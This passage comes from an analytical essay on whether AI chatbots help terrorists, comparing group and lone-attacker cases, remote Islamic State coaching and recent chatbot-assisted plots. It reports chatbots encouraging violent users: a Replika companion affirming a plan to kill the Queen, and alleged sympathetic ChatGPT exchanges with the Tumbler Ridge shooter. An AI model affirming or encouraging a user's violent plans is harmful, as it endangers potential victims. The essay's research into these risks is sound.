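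Pressure of this kind can also provoke violence, as when the threat that had interrupted Aum's work for years prompted its deadliest attack. It probably affects groups more than lone attackers, who have less to move and fewer people to distrust. If AI let a group manage with fewer specialists, the group would have fewer potential informants. But Aum was exposed largely by its premises, its purchases and its violence towards members and their relatives, all of which it would still have had with fewer specialists.

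### Would an expert adviser have made the difference?

These groups may have lacked only expertise, and Aum offers some support for that reading. Its chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, source of money, atmosphere of fear and need to avoid the police. The chemical programme had well-qualified specialists and produced a lethal weapon, while the biological programme had neither. Both programmes were badly managed, so bad management alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, since the two kinds of weapon also differ in how much they depend on practical skill.

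The Soviet programme supports the same conclusion. In the roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asks how the Soviet Union accomplished anything if its management was as bad as she says. Her answer is that it inherited a long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. If so, deep expertise can partly make up for poor organization. Hymans suggests another possibility, that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists escaped close control from Moscow. Iraq, by contrast, began with a reasonably strong group of scientists but soon replaced them with party loyalists, so its lack of expertise was itself a result of bad management.

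Hymans also complains that the book never defines success. A programme can fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. He notes that a leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people, years before the programme had a weapon its generals wanted. A terrorist group might not need to meet those standards. Even so, he calls the idea of a lone attacker making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". He wrote that in 2016, years before today's chatbots, but his reasons were mainly about teams, resources and management.

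On the other reading, the failures were organizational and practical, and advice does not fix those. Aum's leaders already knew about their failures because they had watched them happen. Even if an adviser had diagnosed a problem correctly, the group would still have needed someone willing to report it, a leader willing to listen, and staff who could do the work and stay in one place long enough to improve. The Soviet factory benefited greatly from expert advisers, but they came in person, worked beside the staff and could see what was going wrong.

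This is why the case for an expert does not transfer directly to a chatbot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI can help specialists diagnose problems, but argues that people without training cannot tell good guidance from bad, and that even specialists must test it in the laboratory. Her argument is usually a reason to doubt that AI makes biological weapons easy to produce. But if using the advice takes trained staff, a laboratory and repeated trials, it also implies that an organization with scientists gains more from AI than a novice working alone, as the complementarity hypothesis predicts.

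Bergen describes decades of exaggerated fears but thinks AI and synthetic biology may now make those fears realistic. He notes that terrorists are often well educated. His earlier study with Swati Pandey looked at 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, most of them studying scientific or technical subjects. He also gives weight to the current warnings because they come from the heads of AI companies, not politicians. Neither point removes the organizational obstacles he describes. The Islamic State had plenty of educated recruits, and industry leaders know more about what information their models can provide than about whether a frightened, secretive group could use it.

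Good advice might also have persuaded Aum to give up on biological weapons. Its leaders kept funding them partly because they received false reports of progress, and a trusted adviser might have told them the project was hopeless. They could then have turned to guns or explosives, as some planners in START's records did after abandoning a CBRN plot. That would have made the worst case less likely without necessarily reducing the number of people the sect killed.

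## Where lone attackers fell short, alone and with remote help

Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly even with money, laboratories and scientists. A lone attacker usually has only his own savings, skills and spare time. Three who did serious damage dominate discussion of what one person can do: the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski, and Anders Breivik. They are not typical. In studies that cover dozens of cases, the typical lone attacker trains little and tells other people too much, and better information would solve only some of his problems. Many lone attackers have also had outside advice, from online manuals and later from Islamic State members who coached them by message, and their results are the closest precedent for advice from a chatbot.

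### Three exceptional cases

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to journalists and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010, formally concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades.

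If that conclusion is right, Ivins would have gained almost nothing from a chatbot. His career had given him the technical knowledge and hands-on skill, and his employer supplied the laboratory, the equipment and the bacteria. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* (2010) includes a chart of the hours he spent in the laboratory at night, which investigators took as a sign that he had done the work there after his colleagues went home.

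No court tested the case against Ivins, who apparently killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, and the Justice Department published a response. Ivins also complicates Amodei's argument that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. On the FBI's account, he had both, and he worked at an institution that was supposed to screen for such people. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case*, a study of his mental health that a federal judge authorized in 2009, concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

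Kaczynski had a doctorate in mathematics but no training relevant to making bombs. He planted or posted 16 of them between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23, and was arrested almost 18 years after the first. He did not kill anyone until December 1985, more than seven years after he began, and in 1982 he complained in his journal that he still could not make a lethal bomb. He had patience, a settled aim and a cabin in Montana where nobody disturbed him, and he lived on odd jobs and money from his family. He fell short in execution, and improved slowly by trial and error. He had time to do so because the police did not know who he was for most of that period. They found him only after newspapers published his long essay against industrial society and his brother recognized the ideas in it. Of the three men, Kaczynski is the one whom a knowledgeable adviser might have helped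 most, although he was so hostile to modern technology that he probably would not have used a chatbot.

Breivik's case shows that a person without relevant training can complete a complex plan. He had done no military service and had no technical education. He spent about two years on practical preparations, which he paid for with savings and credit cards. He practised at a shooting club, and in the spring of 2011 he rented a farm to work on a bomb. On 22 July the bomb killed eight people in Oslo. He then killed 69 more on the island of Utøya, nearly all by shooting.

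Even Breivik had to scale back his plan. He told the court that he had intended to set off several bombs but settled for one because the work proved much harder than he had expected. The bomb, which demanded more technical knowledge than the rest of his attack, caused about a tenth of the deaths. Better advice might have let him carry out more of the original plan, but it would have made little difference to the shooting on the island. His purchases could also have given him away. Months before the attack, Norway's security service received his name on a customs list of people who had bought from a foreign supplier, but nobody there followed it up.

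| | Ivins (on the FBI's account) | Kaczynski | Breivik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant training | Decades as a microbiologist | None | Shooting practice only |
| Time | Probably weeks | Almost 18 years from first bomb to arrest | About two years |
| Money and premises | His employer's laboratory | A cabin, odd jobs, family money | Savings, credit cards, a rented farm |
| Gap that remained | None | Execution, for years | Execution, in part |
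| People killed | 5 | 3 | 77 |

In a study of 55 lone attackers, Schuurman and colleagues call Kaczynski and Breivik exceptional in both their isolation and their capability. Ivins was also atypical, since very few people who want to commit mass murder have a career in the relevant science. All three are famous because they succeeded. Their cases show that one person with the right profession or enough time can sometimes overcome every obstacle, but not how many others tried something similar and gave up.

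### Training, preparation and leakage

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 lone attackers, including some isolated pairs, and found no common profile. In 79 percent of cases, other people knew about the attacker's extremist commitment, and in 64 percent, family or friends knew about a specific intention to take part in terrorism. Researchers use the term "leakage" for an attacker's disclosure of intent before the attack.

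Schuurman and colleagues took the 43 best-documented cases from that sample, added a dozen others, and recorded 198 details of how each person planned and prepared. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the share of cases in which they found no information.

| | Yes | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Had military or paramilitary training | 15% | 7% |
| Took firearms training | 35% | 29% |
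| Practised shooting alone | 33% | 33% |
| Looked for extra money | 13% | 29% |
| Acquired a remote place to prepare | 11% | 6% |
| Had help with planning | 16% | 11% |
| Had help with preparation | 29% | 7% |
| Took steps to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
| Told others of their extremist views | 86% | 7% |
| Told others of a specific plan | 26% | 7% |

These figures only partly support the claim that lone attackers mainly lack knowledge. Sixty-two percent chose firearms, which take little technical knowledge to use but a good deal of practice to use well. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited experience with weapons may explain why lone attacks kill fewer people than group attacks. This explanation is weaker if we count only the attackers whose history is known, since about half of them had firearms training and about half practised by themselves.

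Knowledge probably mattered more to the 44 percent who tried to build explosive devices. It may also have mattered to the roughly 16 people in the sample who had help with preparation, some of whom received guidance on making weapons. A chatbot could most directly replace those helpers. It would be less useful to the majority, who prepared without help and mostly chose methods they could manage.

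Few of the 55 looked for money or rented premises, but this does not show that acquisition is easy for lone attackers, because whether an attacker has an acquisition gap depends on his plan. Someone who intends to use a gun he already owns has no gap, and fewer than half of the firearms in the study were bought specifically for an attack. The same person would have a gap if he adopted a more ambitious plan, and advice on how to carry out that plan would not pay for what he needed.

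Leakage was a more general weakness. Fifty-eight percent of the attackers gave other people the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and 27 percent were already suspected of terrorism while they prepared. Schuurman and colleagues attribute this to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. An adviser could help with inexperience, but it is harder to see how one would curb a desire for infamy, which gives an attacker a reason to talk. Schuurman and colleagues add that the few who do keep quiet, such as Kaczynski and Breivik, are among the most dangerous, so it is only somewhat reassuring that the average lone attacker is detectable.

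The leakage figures may be too high because Schuurman and colleagues chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations, and people who talk to their families and post online leave more information behind. The sample also leans towards people who got far with their plans. Three-quarters carried out an attack, and police arrested the rest at an advanced stage. Like the attack databases, the sample omits anyone who gave up early.

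Later work with better sources found that lone attackers prepare more than the image of the impulsive loner suggests. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* uses non-public data on lone attackers in the United Kingdom and reports that the vast majority showed signs of planning and of gaining capability, "both psychologically and technically", before their attack or arrest. Psychological capability means being able to bring oneself to kill. Schuurman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people acting alone find this harder than members of groups, who have comrades to persuade them that violence is acceptable.

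Schuurman and colleagues also argue that few people can stay motivated to carry out an attack unless they believe they are able to. Even poor advice might therefore have an effect, because a person who is losing heart might continue if a manual or an adviser convinces him that his plan is feasible, whether or not it is. This would lead to more attempts, many of them poorly planned.

### What online manuals could not teach

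By the 2000s a lone attacker with an internet connection could read instructions that had once circulated only inside organizations. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputed the common assumption that this would make training camps unnecessary. He distinguished abstract technical knowledge, or *techne*, from practical knowledge gained through experience, or *mētis*. A manual can convey *techne* but not *mētis*, which largely corresponds to tacit knowledge.

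Kenney's argument draws on five months of fieldwork on Islamic militancy in Britain and Spain. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), militants learned technical matters from manuals with detailed, systematic instruction, and some also attended camps where experienced practitioners taught them. General education was a poor substitute for either. Medical doctors were behind the attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, which killed nobody except one of the attackers. The plotters had also researched online and bought some of what they needed there. The attacks failed despite the plotters' intelligence, medical training, money and written information.

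Breivik, who struck a year after Kenney published, fits Kenney's account of how people gain practical knowledge. He had no teacher and had never attended a camp, but he learned through months of work on the farm, not from instructions alone. Kaczynski did the same over a much longer period. A determined reader can therefore work out the practical part that a manual omits, though most readers will not persist. Doing this alone takes time, produces failures, and gives other people more chances to notice.

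In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues collected public information on 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in British courts or died carrying out an attack in the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2014. Fifty-four percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their intended activity, as had 76 percent in cases since 2012. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack. Only one in ten had gone online to overcome a particular obstacle in planning an attack, the use most like asking a chatbot for help.

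The number of offenders each year did not rise substantially as online learning spread. An earlier study by Gill and Corner also found that the internet had changed how lone attackers radicalized and learned without increasing their number. Online material seems to have replaced other ways of learning more than it created additional attackers.

Whether plotters learned online depended on what they were planning. The odds of having learned online were 3.34 times higher for those who planned to use explosives than for other attack plotters, and 4.5 times higher for those who chose government targets than for those who chose civilians. People planning simple attacks had less to look up. Any figure on how many attackers use a tool can therefore be misleading, because ambitious plotters may use it more even if it didn't make them ambitious.

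Gill and colleagues also compared lone attackers with members of cells, but their article is inconsistent. The abstract lists acting in a cell among the factors associated with learning online. The results and discussion give the opposite finding, that the odds of learning online were 2.64 times higher for lone attackers, and Gill and colleagues explain this by the human, technical and financial resources that cells can pool. This version is more likely to be correct, since they build an argument on it. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because odds are not probabilities. If half of the cell members had learned online, an odds ratio of 2.64 would mean that about 73 percent of lone attackers had.

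Read this way, the comparison supports the substitution hypothesis that people without partners look online for what partners would have told them. Lone attackers who had tried and failed to recruit others were especially likely to have learned online. Yet other results in the same study favour complementarity. Those who learned online had more than four times the odds of having dealt face to face with a network of sympathizers, compared with those who did not. Plotters who had attended training camps were also more likely to learn online, so those with the best access to teachers did not rely on them alone. Gill and colleagues suggest that plotters use online and in-person sources for different purposes, for instance getting technical information online and discussing the legitimacy of a target in person.

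These figures show that most recent offenders learned something online, but they don't measure uplift, because the study cannot show how many would have failed without it. Gill and colleagues had to count every unreported behaviour as absent, so an offender who received more press coverage could look like a heavier user of the internet. Only 14 percent of the convictions concerned a completed attack.

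### Coaching by message

The Islamic State's virtual planners could answer an attacker's questions, which a manual cannot do, and they claimed to have experience. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) attributes the method to military pressure and tighter border controls in Turkey, which had made it harder for the organization to send trained fighters home to attack the West. Its leaders turned instead to people already in the West, whom planners recruited through messaging apps.

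Researchers have called these people virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs and cybercoaches, but the terms differ in scope. According to VOX-Pol's *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, "cyber coaching" refers specifically to teaching a perpetrator which methods to use, while "virtual entrepreneur" also covers tasks such as advising people on travel to Syria. Researchers who count every contact will therefore find far more coaching than those who count only technical instruction.

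Such contact was common in Europe. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots and attacks linked to the Islamic State between 2014 and October 2016, or 16 if we leave out those involving people who had fought abroad. In the United States, *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* counts some form of digital contact in 8 of 38 domestic plots from March 2014 to March 2017, six of them in 2015.

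The coaches supplied more than knowledge. *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (2017) reports that a Melbourne man who planned an attack for Anzac Day in 2015 received instructions on choosing targets, making tactical preparations, keeping up his commitment and ensuring publicity. In the American cases, coaches similarly named targets, gave religious approval, asked for videos that the organization could release afterwards, and in one case arranged for $700 to reach a recruit. They encouraged people and connected them with other extremists more often than they directed plots.

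Remote coaches also changed what people intended to do. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio wanted to travel to Syria until Junaid Hussain, the best known of the English-speaking coaches, steered him towards an attack at home. Emanuel Lutchman of New York hoped to join the Islamic State in Libya, but his coach told him to prove himself first with an attack in the United States. Each man gained a new plan and someone who expected him to carry it out, though neither became more capable. Such persuasion did not always work, and a Minnesota man refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack.

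Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, found that 89 percent of the 57 plots that the Islamic State directed remotely between 2014 and 2020 failed, which leaves about six successes. Most of the successful plots used simple weapons such as knives and vehicles. Rakhmat Akhilov, who killed five people in Stockholm in 2017, received guidance from two Islamic State operatives through messaging apps. According to the 2018 article on virtual planners, virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had also been less successful than those by returning foreign fighters, who had training and combat experience.

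Dass suggests that the failures happened because the authorities could intercept the communications and the people on the ground lacked experience. American court records illustrate both problems. The three accomplices Lutchman recruited were all working for the FBI. His coach, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, also put Mohamed Jalloh of Virginia in touch with someone who was supposed to help him plan an attack but was an FBI informant. In India, coaches spent 17 months on a small group of sympathizers, who had carried out no attack when police arrested them. A coach thousands of miles away could not judge whether his recruit was competent or whether the recruit's friends could be trusted.

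The Melbourne plotter also could not judge his remote adviser's expertise. The adviser was a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom who pretended to be an experienced jihadist, according to AVERT's *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State*. Police arrested the plotter a week before the date he had chosen. The boy had no expertise to pass on, but he still helped an adult develop a plan for murder. This suggests that advice can influence people partly because they believe it comes from an authority.

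Coaching may still have helped, despite the failure rate. Coaches worked with whoever got in touch, and people who need a stranger's help to plan an attack are probably less capable than average to begin with. Without coaching, many of the failed plots might have got nowhere. The count may also miss some successes, because an attack that looks inspired can later turn out to have been guided. French authorities initially thought that lone attackers with no direction from the Islamic State had carried out at least two attacks linked to Rachid Kassim, a member of the group. Kassim is thought to have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that France foiled in 2016, which suggests that one coach could generate many attempts even if few succeeded.

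Coaching was also fragile, because it depended on a few individuals. Hussain's group, which the FBI called "the Legion", had around a dozen members. Air strikes killed three of them in 2015 and 2016, and the number of remotely planned plots fell sharply after 2016. Dass links the fall both to the deaths of key planners and to the organization's loss of territory, which damaged its appeal.

The most lethal recent attacks with a remote element also had substantial physical support. Four gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. Russian investigators alleged that a planner had guided them through a messaging app, but the gunmen also had links to a wider network in Dagestan and possibly in Turkey and Tajikistan. One of the bombers who struck the Iranian city of Kerman that January had reportedly trained at a camp in Afghanistan. Dass concludes that virtual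 planning often fails to produce large-scale attacks without coordination and logistics on the ground. Remote advice helped most where an organization had already supplied people and training, as the complementarity hypothesis predicts.

### Is a chatbot more like a manual or a coach?

Anyone can consult a chatbot or a manual without first finding an organization and winning its trust. The Islamic State's English-speaking coaches, by contrast, were few enough for air strikes to disrupt their work. But a chatbot, like a manual, cannot demonstrate a task in person, so Kenney's objection still partly applies, particularly to hands-on skills.

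But a chatbot can respond to mistakes. Someone in Kaczynski's position might fail fewer times if he got a useful diagnosis after each failure. How many fewer depends on whether he could describe what had happened and recognize a wrong answer. The doctors of 2007 were educated and had plenty of information, yet they still misjudged a practical task. Their failure is weak evidence about interactive help, though, because they could not get feedback from what they had found online.

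A chatbot may have more technical knowledge than most of the human coaches did. Hussain was a former hacker, and the Melbourne plotter's adviser was a schoolboy. Their record doesn't show the most that a well-informed adviser could do for a lone attacker. It is better evidence of the problems that remained even when someone was willing to answer questions at any hour, which were mainly inexperience, poor judgement and the police.

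Besides talking with recruits, coaches sent money, made introductions, vouched for them and promised that the organization would claim the attack. They also approached people and pressed them to act. A chatbot has no such organization behind it and, unlike Hussain, does not want the attack to happen. Its developers generally train it to refuse requests for help with one. The nearest equivalent to a coach's encouragement would be a chatbot that agreed too readily with a user who had already decided to attack.

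Contact with a known terrorist can bring an attacker to the attention of the intelligence services, and a search for comrades can lead him to an informant. An attacker who relied only on a chatbot would avoid both risks, though the company that runs it might notice the conversation and report it. He might also still tell family, friends or coworkers what he intended. In the study by Schuurman and colleagues, when lone attackers disclosed a specific wish to cause harm, they did so offline in 71 percent of cases.

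## AI chatbots in the plots of lone attackers

Several research groups now collect cases in which an attacker used a chatbot while preparing violence. The best-known of these attackers acted alone. That could mean that chatbots help lone attackers most, or that police and journalists learn more about how lone attackers use them than about how groups do. Even in well-documented cases, it is hard to show that the chatbot changed what the attacker could do.

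### Three collections of cases

*"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research institute in The Hague, has the narrowest rules for inclusion. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova examine twelve violent plots that chatbots supported, with a focus on Europe and North America. They look at operational use and leave out propaganda, for which many extremists already use AI. ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in the two regions since the beginning of 2025, or about one every two months.

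Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works with technology companies on terrorist use of the internet, counts cases more broadly. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026) that its tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI "served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, adds that all the cases are public and that they cover violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism. A school shooting with no political aim could therefore qualify. In November 2026, four months after Hadley's article, Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* gave the same totals.

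The figure of 70 deaths counts people killed in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, whether or not the AI made a difference. A single attack can also account for a noticeable share of the total, as the eight people killed at Tumbler Ridge in Canada make up about a tenth of it. Hadley does not divide the total between lone attackers and groups, or by the stage at which they used AI. He argues that researchers should separate use directed by an organization from the radicalization of individuals, and he gives more weight to radicalization.

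The third collection is a database, covering a single year, of plots and attacks in which AI played a part in operational planning. Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe it in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, an article for Militant Wire that Small Wars Journal featured. They compare the rise in AI use in 2025 with extremists' long reliance on forums and messaging apps for guidance, which they consider especially common among lone attackers and people inspired by an organization. In their cases, attackers used AI to learn, to picture the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Most of these uses fall under planning and technical knowledge, and some under acquisition.

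These collections should not be added together, because they draw on many of the same news reports and court cases, and Webber also works for Tech Against Terrorism. Each includes only plots in which somebody used AI, so none can show whether those plots succeeded more often than plots without it, and collecting more such cases would not change that.

### Who used chatbots, and at what stage

The cases that researchers name give a rough idea of who the users were. The table combines examples from ICCT, Varga's *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026), and Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) with the 2021 plot against Queen Elizabeth II.

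| Case | Attacker or suspect | Reported use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | One man | Encouragement | Arrested in the grounds |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Special Forces soldier | Planning | Attacker died |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | One bomber | Technical research | Attacker died |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 16-year-old | Six months of planning, and a manifesto | Three classmates stabbed |
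| New York, June 2025 | One man | Making a device, by his own account | Arrested |
| Tira, Israel, 2025 | 16-year-old | Research on methods | Attempted attack on police |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | One attacker | Disputed | Eight people killed |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Teenager | Planning, according to police | Arrested before any attack |

As far as the public record shows, all eight carried out or planned their attacks alone. In the Palm Springs case, however, prosecutors later charged a second man with supplying materials to the bomber. If the charge was right, a chatbot helped the bomber with research and a person helped him get materials, which is roughly the division we would expect if software can provide only some of what an attacker lacks.

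The more technically difficult plans did not kill more people. Three cases involved explosives, where advice should matter most, but the only people killed in them were two of the attackers. The deadliest case was a shooting, though a chatbot may still have contributed to it.

At least three of the eight were teenagers. Teenagers have little money or experience and few useful contacts, so free advice from a chatbot might help them more than most people. They are also likely to use chatbots routinely. The Finnish attacker used one to draft his manifesto, which earlier attackers did without help.

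### Three cases and their counterfactuals

Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot on Replika, a companionship app. He called the chatbot Sarai and treated it as a romantic partner. When he told it about his plan, its replies encouraged him. This was almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the software's technical ability played no part in the plot. A British court later convicted him of treason, not terrorism.

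Chail's plan was so simple that none of the four capability gaps explains much about it. Sarai may have mattered more to his resolve, by giving him some of the approval that group members get from their comrades. The chatbot would then have substituted for a group's approval rather than its expertise.

Chail might still have gone to Windsor without Sarai. His sentencing court heard that he had earlier applied for military and police jobs that could have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the aim. It is harder to say whether he would have kept to it without the chatbot. Thousands of messages show a strong attachment, but he might have written just as many if he was already determined.

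The Las Vegas case is almost the reverse. On 1 January 2025, a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel and died by suicide, killing nobody else. He had used ChatGPT while preparing. Few lone attackers have had comparable military training. Without the chatbot, he could probably have found what he wanted in other ways and would most likely have done something similar, perhaps after a longer search.

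AI may still help trained people. The complementarity hypothesis predicts that they should make better use of advice than novices do, and the modest result in Las Vegas is not a fair test of that prediction. Wells discusses three violent incidents, including this one, and doubts that at least two of them clearly count as terrorism. A man who mainly wanted to end his own life in public may not have been trying to kill as many people as he could. The case does show that people use chatbots for tasks they could manage without them.

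The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was the deadliest of the three and is the hardest to assess. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, five of them pupils at the town's secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police. According to news reports and later lawsuits, the company's automated systems had flagged the account for activity related to gun violence, and she later used a second one.

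Much of the rest is allegation. The complaints Varga summarizes allege that several OpenAI employees recommended contacting the police, but that the company's leaders decided the conversations did not show an "imminent and credible" risk. They also allege that the chatbot accumulated detailed information about the attacker over months and responded with the sympathy of a close friend. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from her conversations. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not answer the agency's requests for comment. The police, whose investigation was still open, said only that every company had complied with their requests for information. The government of British Columbia is among those suing OpenAI, so courts may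 test the evidence.

One question is whether the attack would have happened if the attacker had never used a chatbot. School shootings were common long before chatbots existed, and nothing on the public record shows that she relied on one for an ability she lacked. But if the lawsuits are right about her relationship with the chatbot, it could have strengthened her intention or kept her from talking to someone who might have objected. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what she intended before the conversations began.

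The second is what would have happened if OpenAI had reported her in June 2025. The police would have had eight months to act, though they might still not have stopped her. OpenAI's chief executive has apologized to the community, and the company says it would refer such an account to the police under its current rules. The chatbot may have encouraged her, but her use of it also produced a warning that could have exposed her.

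### The argument that AI reinforces an existing trend

In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian argue that AI is likely to strengthen existing trends in terrorism, including the one towards lone attackers. In the United States, they write, the most persistent threat often comes from radicalized individuals and small cells who have many contacts online but no formal organization. Such people can immediately adopt a free commercial product, which may let them do work that used to take more people, expertise, time and money.

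Byman and Subrahmanian think the largest social effect may be on radicalization. People have often entered extremist movements through friends, relatives or a persuasive recruiter. A chatbot that answers questions, agrees with grievances and keeps a conversation going for months could do part of what those people did, especially for someone who is isolated. Varga similarly argues that chatbots trained on users' approval tend to agree with those users, whereas family and friends often push back. He admits that some of his proposed mechanisms extend older theories of radicalization and do not rest on direct evidence.

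If chatbots radicalize people, there should be more lone attackers, and if they help with planning, attackers should become more competent. Byman and Subrahmanian expect only modest gains in competence because untrained people often fail through stress, inexperience or poor organization on the day of the attack. They are also cautious about predicting more attackers, since most isolated people never become violent and contact with extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

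The earlier spread of online learning brought no substantial increase in British terrorism offenders, which gives some reason to doubt that chatbots will increase the number of attackers. However, websites did not offer companionship, so chatbots could affect motivation in a way that websites did not. Attack counts cannot yet show whether they do, because the trend towards lone attackers began well before chatbots and could have continued after 2022 with or without any effect from AI.

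One of the brief's examples, the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, fits the lone-attacker argument poorly. The brief cites it to show how AI can help people with little expertise. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main accused learned from ChatGPT, but they also link him to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. He had also used YouTube. The case may show that AI helps an inexperienced person, but it offers little evidence on whether AI helps people without an organization more than people with one.

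### Why lone attackers' use is easier to see

A lone attacker usually does all his own research, often on one phone. If he is caught or killed, the police can search the phone and ask the chatbot's provider for his records. Prosecutors then describe the conversations in court, or journalists learn of them, and the case can enter a collection of such cases.

In an organization, the person who uses the chatbot may not be the one who carries out the attack. He may work in another country, or in territory where police can't seize his computer. If soldiers or intelligence officers capture it, they have reasons to keep its contents secret. A group could therefore use AI constantly and leave no public trace, even after police arrest the attacker.

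This difference in how often chatbot use becomes public could make lone attackers look much more likely than groups to use AI, even if they aren't. Suppose 100 lone attackers and 100 groups all use chatbots equally, and their use becomes public in 60 of the lone cases and 10 of the group cases. Anyone counting public cases would find six lone attackers for every group and might conclude that AI appeals mainly to people without accomplices.

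Geography adds to the effect because ICCT concentrates on Europe and North America, and most recent attackers in Europe acted alone. If four-fifths of plots in a region involve one person, then about ten of any twelve plots involving a chatbot should also involve one person, even if lone attackers and groups are equally likely to use AI. Researchers would have to find a larger share to show that lone attackers are more likely than groups to use chatbots.

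Some lone attackers' use of chatbots also stays hidden. Varga argues that in nearly all the recent cases he examined, existing counter-terrorism monitoring could not detect the chatbot conversations. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he developed a system that monitors people's conversations with AI. His basic point is still sound, since private chats do not appear on forums that investigators can read. Like attack databases, the collections omit people who gave up early. Hadley adds that arrests and prosecutions are a "lagging indicator", because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges.

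Public cases therefore understate how much both lone attackers and groups use chatbots, probably by more for groups. The cases show that lone attackers use chatbots to prepare violence, but they are poor evidence that lone attackers do so more than groups.

### Use is not uplift

Even a complete list of users would not show how much AI had helped them. Wells wrote in September 2025 that none of the public cases seemed to involve a capability that would have been hard to get another way. He still expected AI to appear in more investigations, because many people now use chatbots instead of search engines. An increase might therefore reflect ordinary chatbot use rather than innovation by terrorists.

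If 60 percent of people of an attacker's age use chatbots regularly, we should expect to find one on roughly 60 percent of attackers' phones, even if chatbots never helped anyone commit violence. The number of cases with an AI element will rise as ordinary use rises, so a fast-growing collection of such cases could simply reflect the growing popularity of chatbots.

The same caution applies to other consumer technology. In their article on the Islamic State and AI, Broekaert and Clarke discuss Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, simple and already on sale. They mention that the man who carried out the Islamic State-inspired attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses for reconnaissance. The glasses may have been convenient, but a person can scout a street without them.

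Hadley thinks a chatbot's small contributions accumulate over a long exchange, as it clears up a misunderstanding, removes a hesitation or makes the person feel that somebody takes the project seriously. He thinks sceptics miss this because they look for one decisive answer that turns someone who could not carry out an attack into someone who can. His view fits the evidence from human coaches, who often supplied more encouragement than expertise. Sceptics who say that AI has so far brought terrorists only efficiency may therefore be right about technical knowledge but miss an effect on persistence.

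But an effect made of many small contributions is also hard to disprove, because almost any long conversation will contain something that might have helped. The case for uplift would be stronger if an attacker had been stuck and made progress after using a chatbot, or had returned to a plan he had dropped as too difficult. There should also be evidence that he had tried other sources and found them inadequate.

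Chat records could supply some of this evidence. A search history lists what a person looked for, but a long conversation may also reveal what he already knew, what confused him and whether an answer changed his plans. Messages are usually dated, so investigators could compare them with the timing of his purchases and practice. Researchers had to reconstruct Kaczynski's years of failure from his journals, and an attacker who uses a chatbot may leave a similar record without meaning to. However, few chat records have become public in full, and prosecutors and plaintiffs are likely to select the most incriminating extracts.

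### When the record exposes the plot

A chatbot's records can also reveal a plot before the attack. Lone attackers often tell family or friends what they intend. If one confides in a chatbot, the company that runs it has a record of the conversation and may be scanning for signs of violence.

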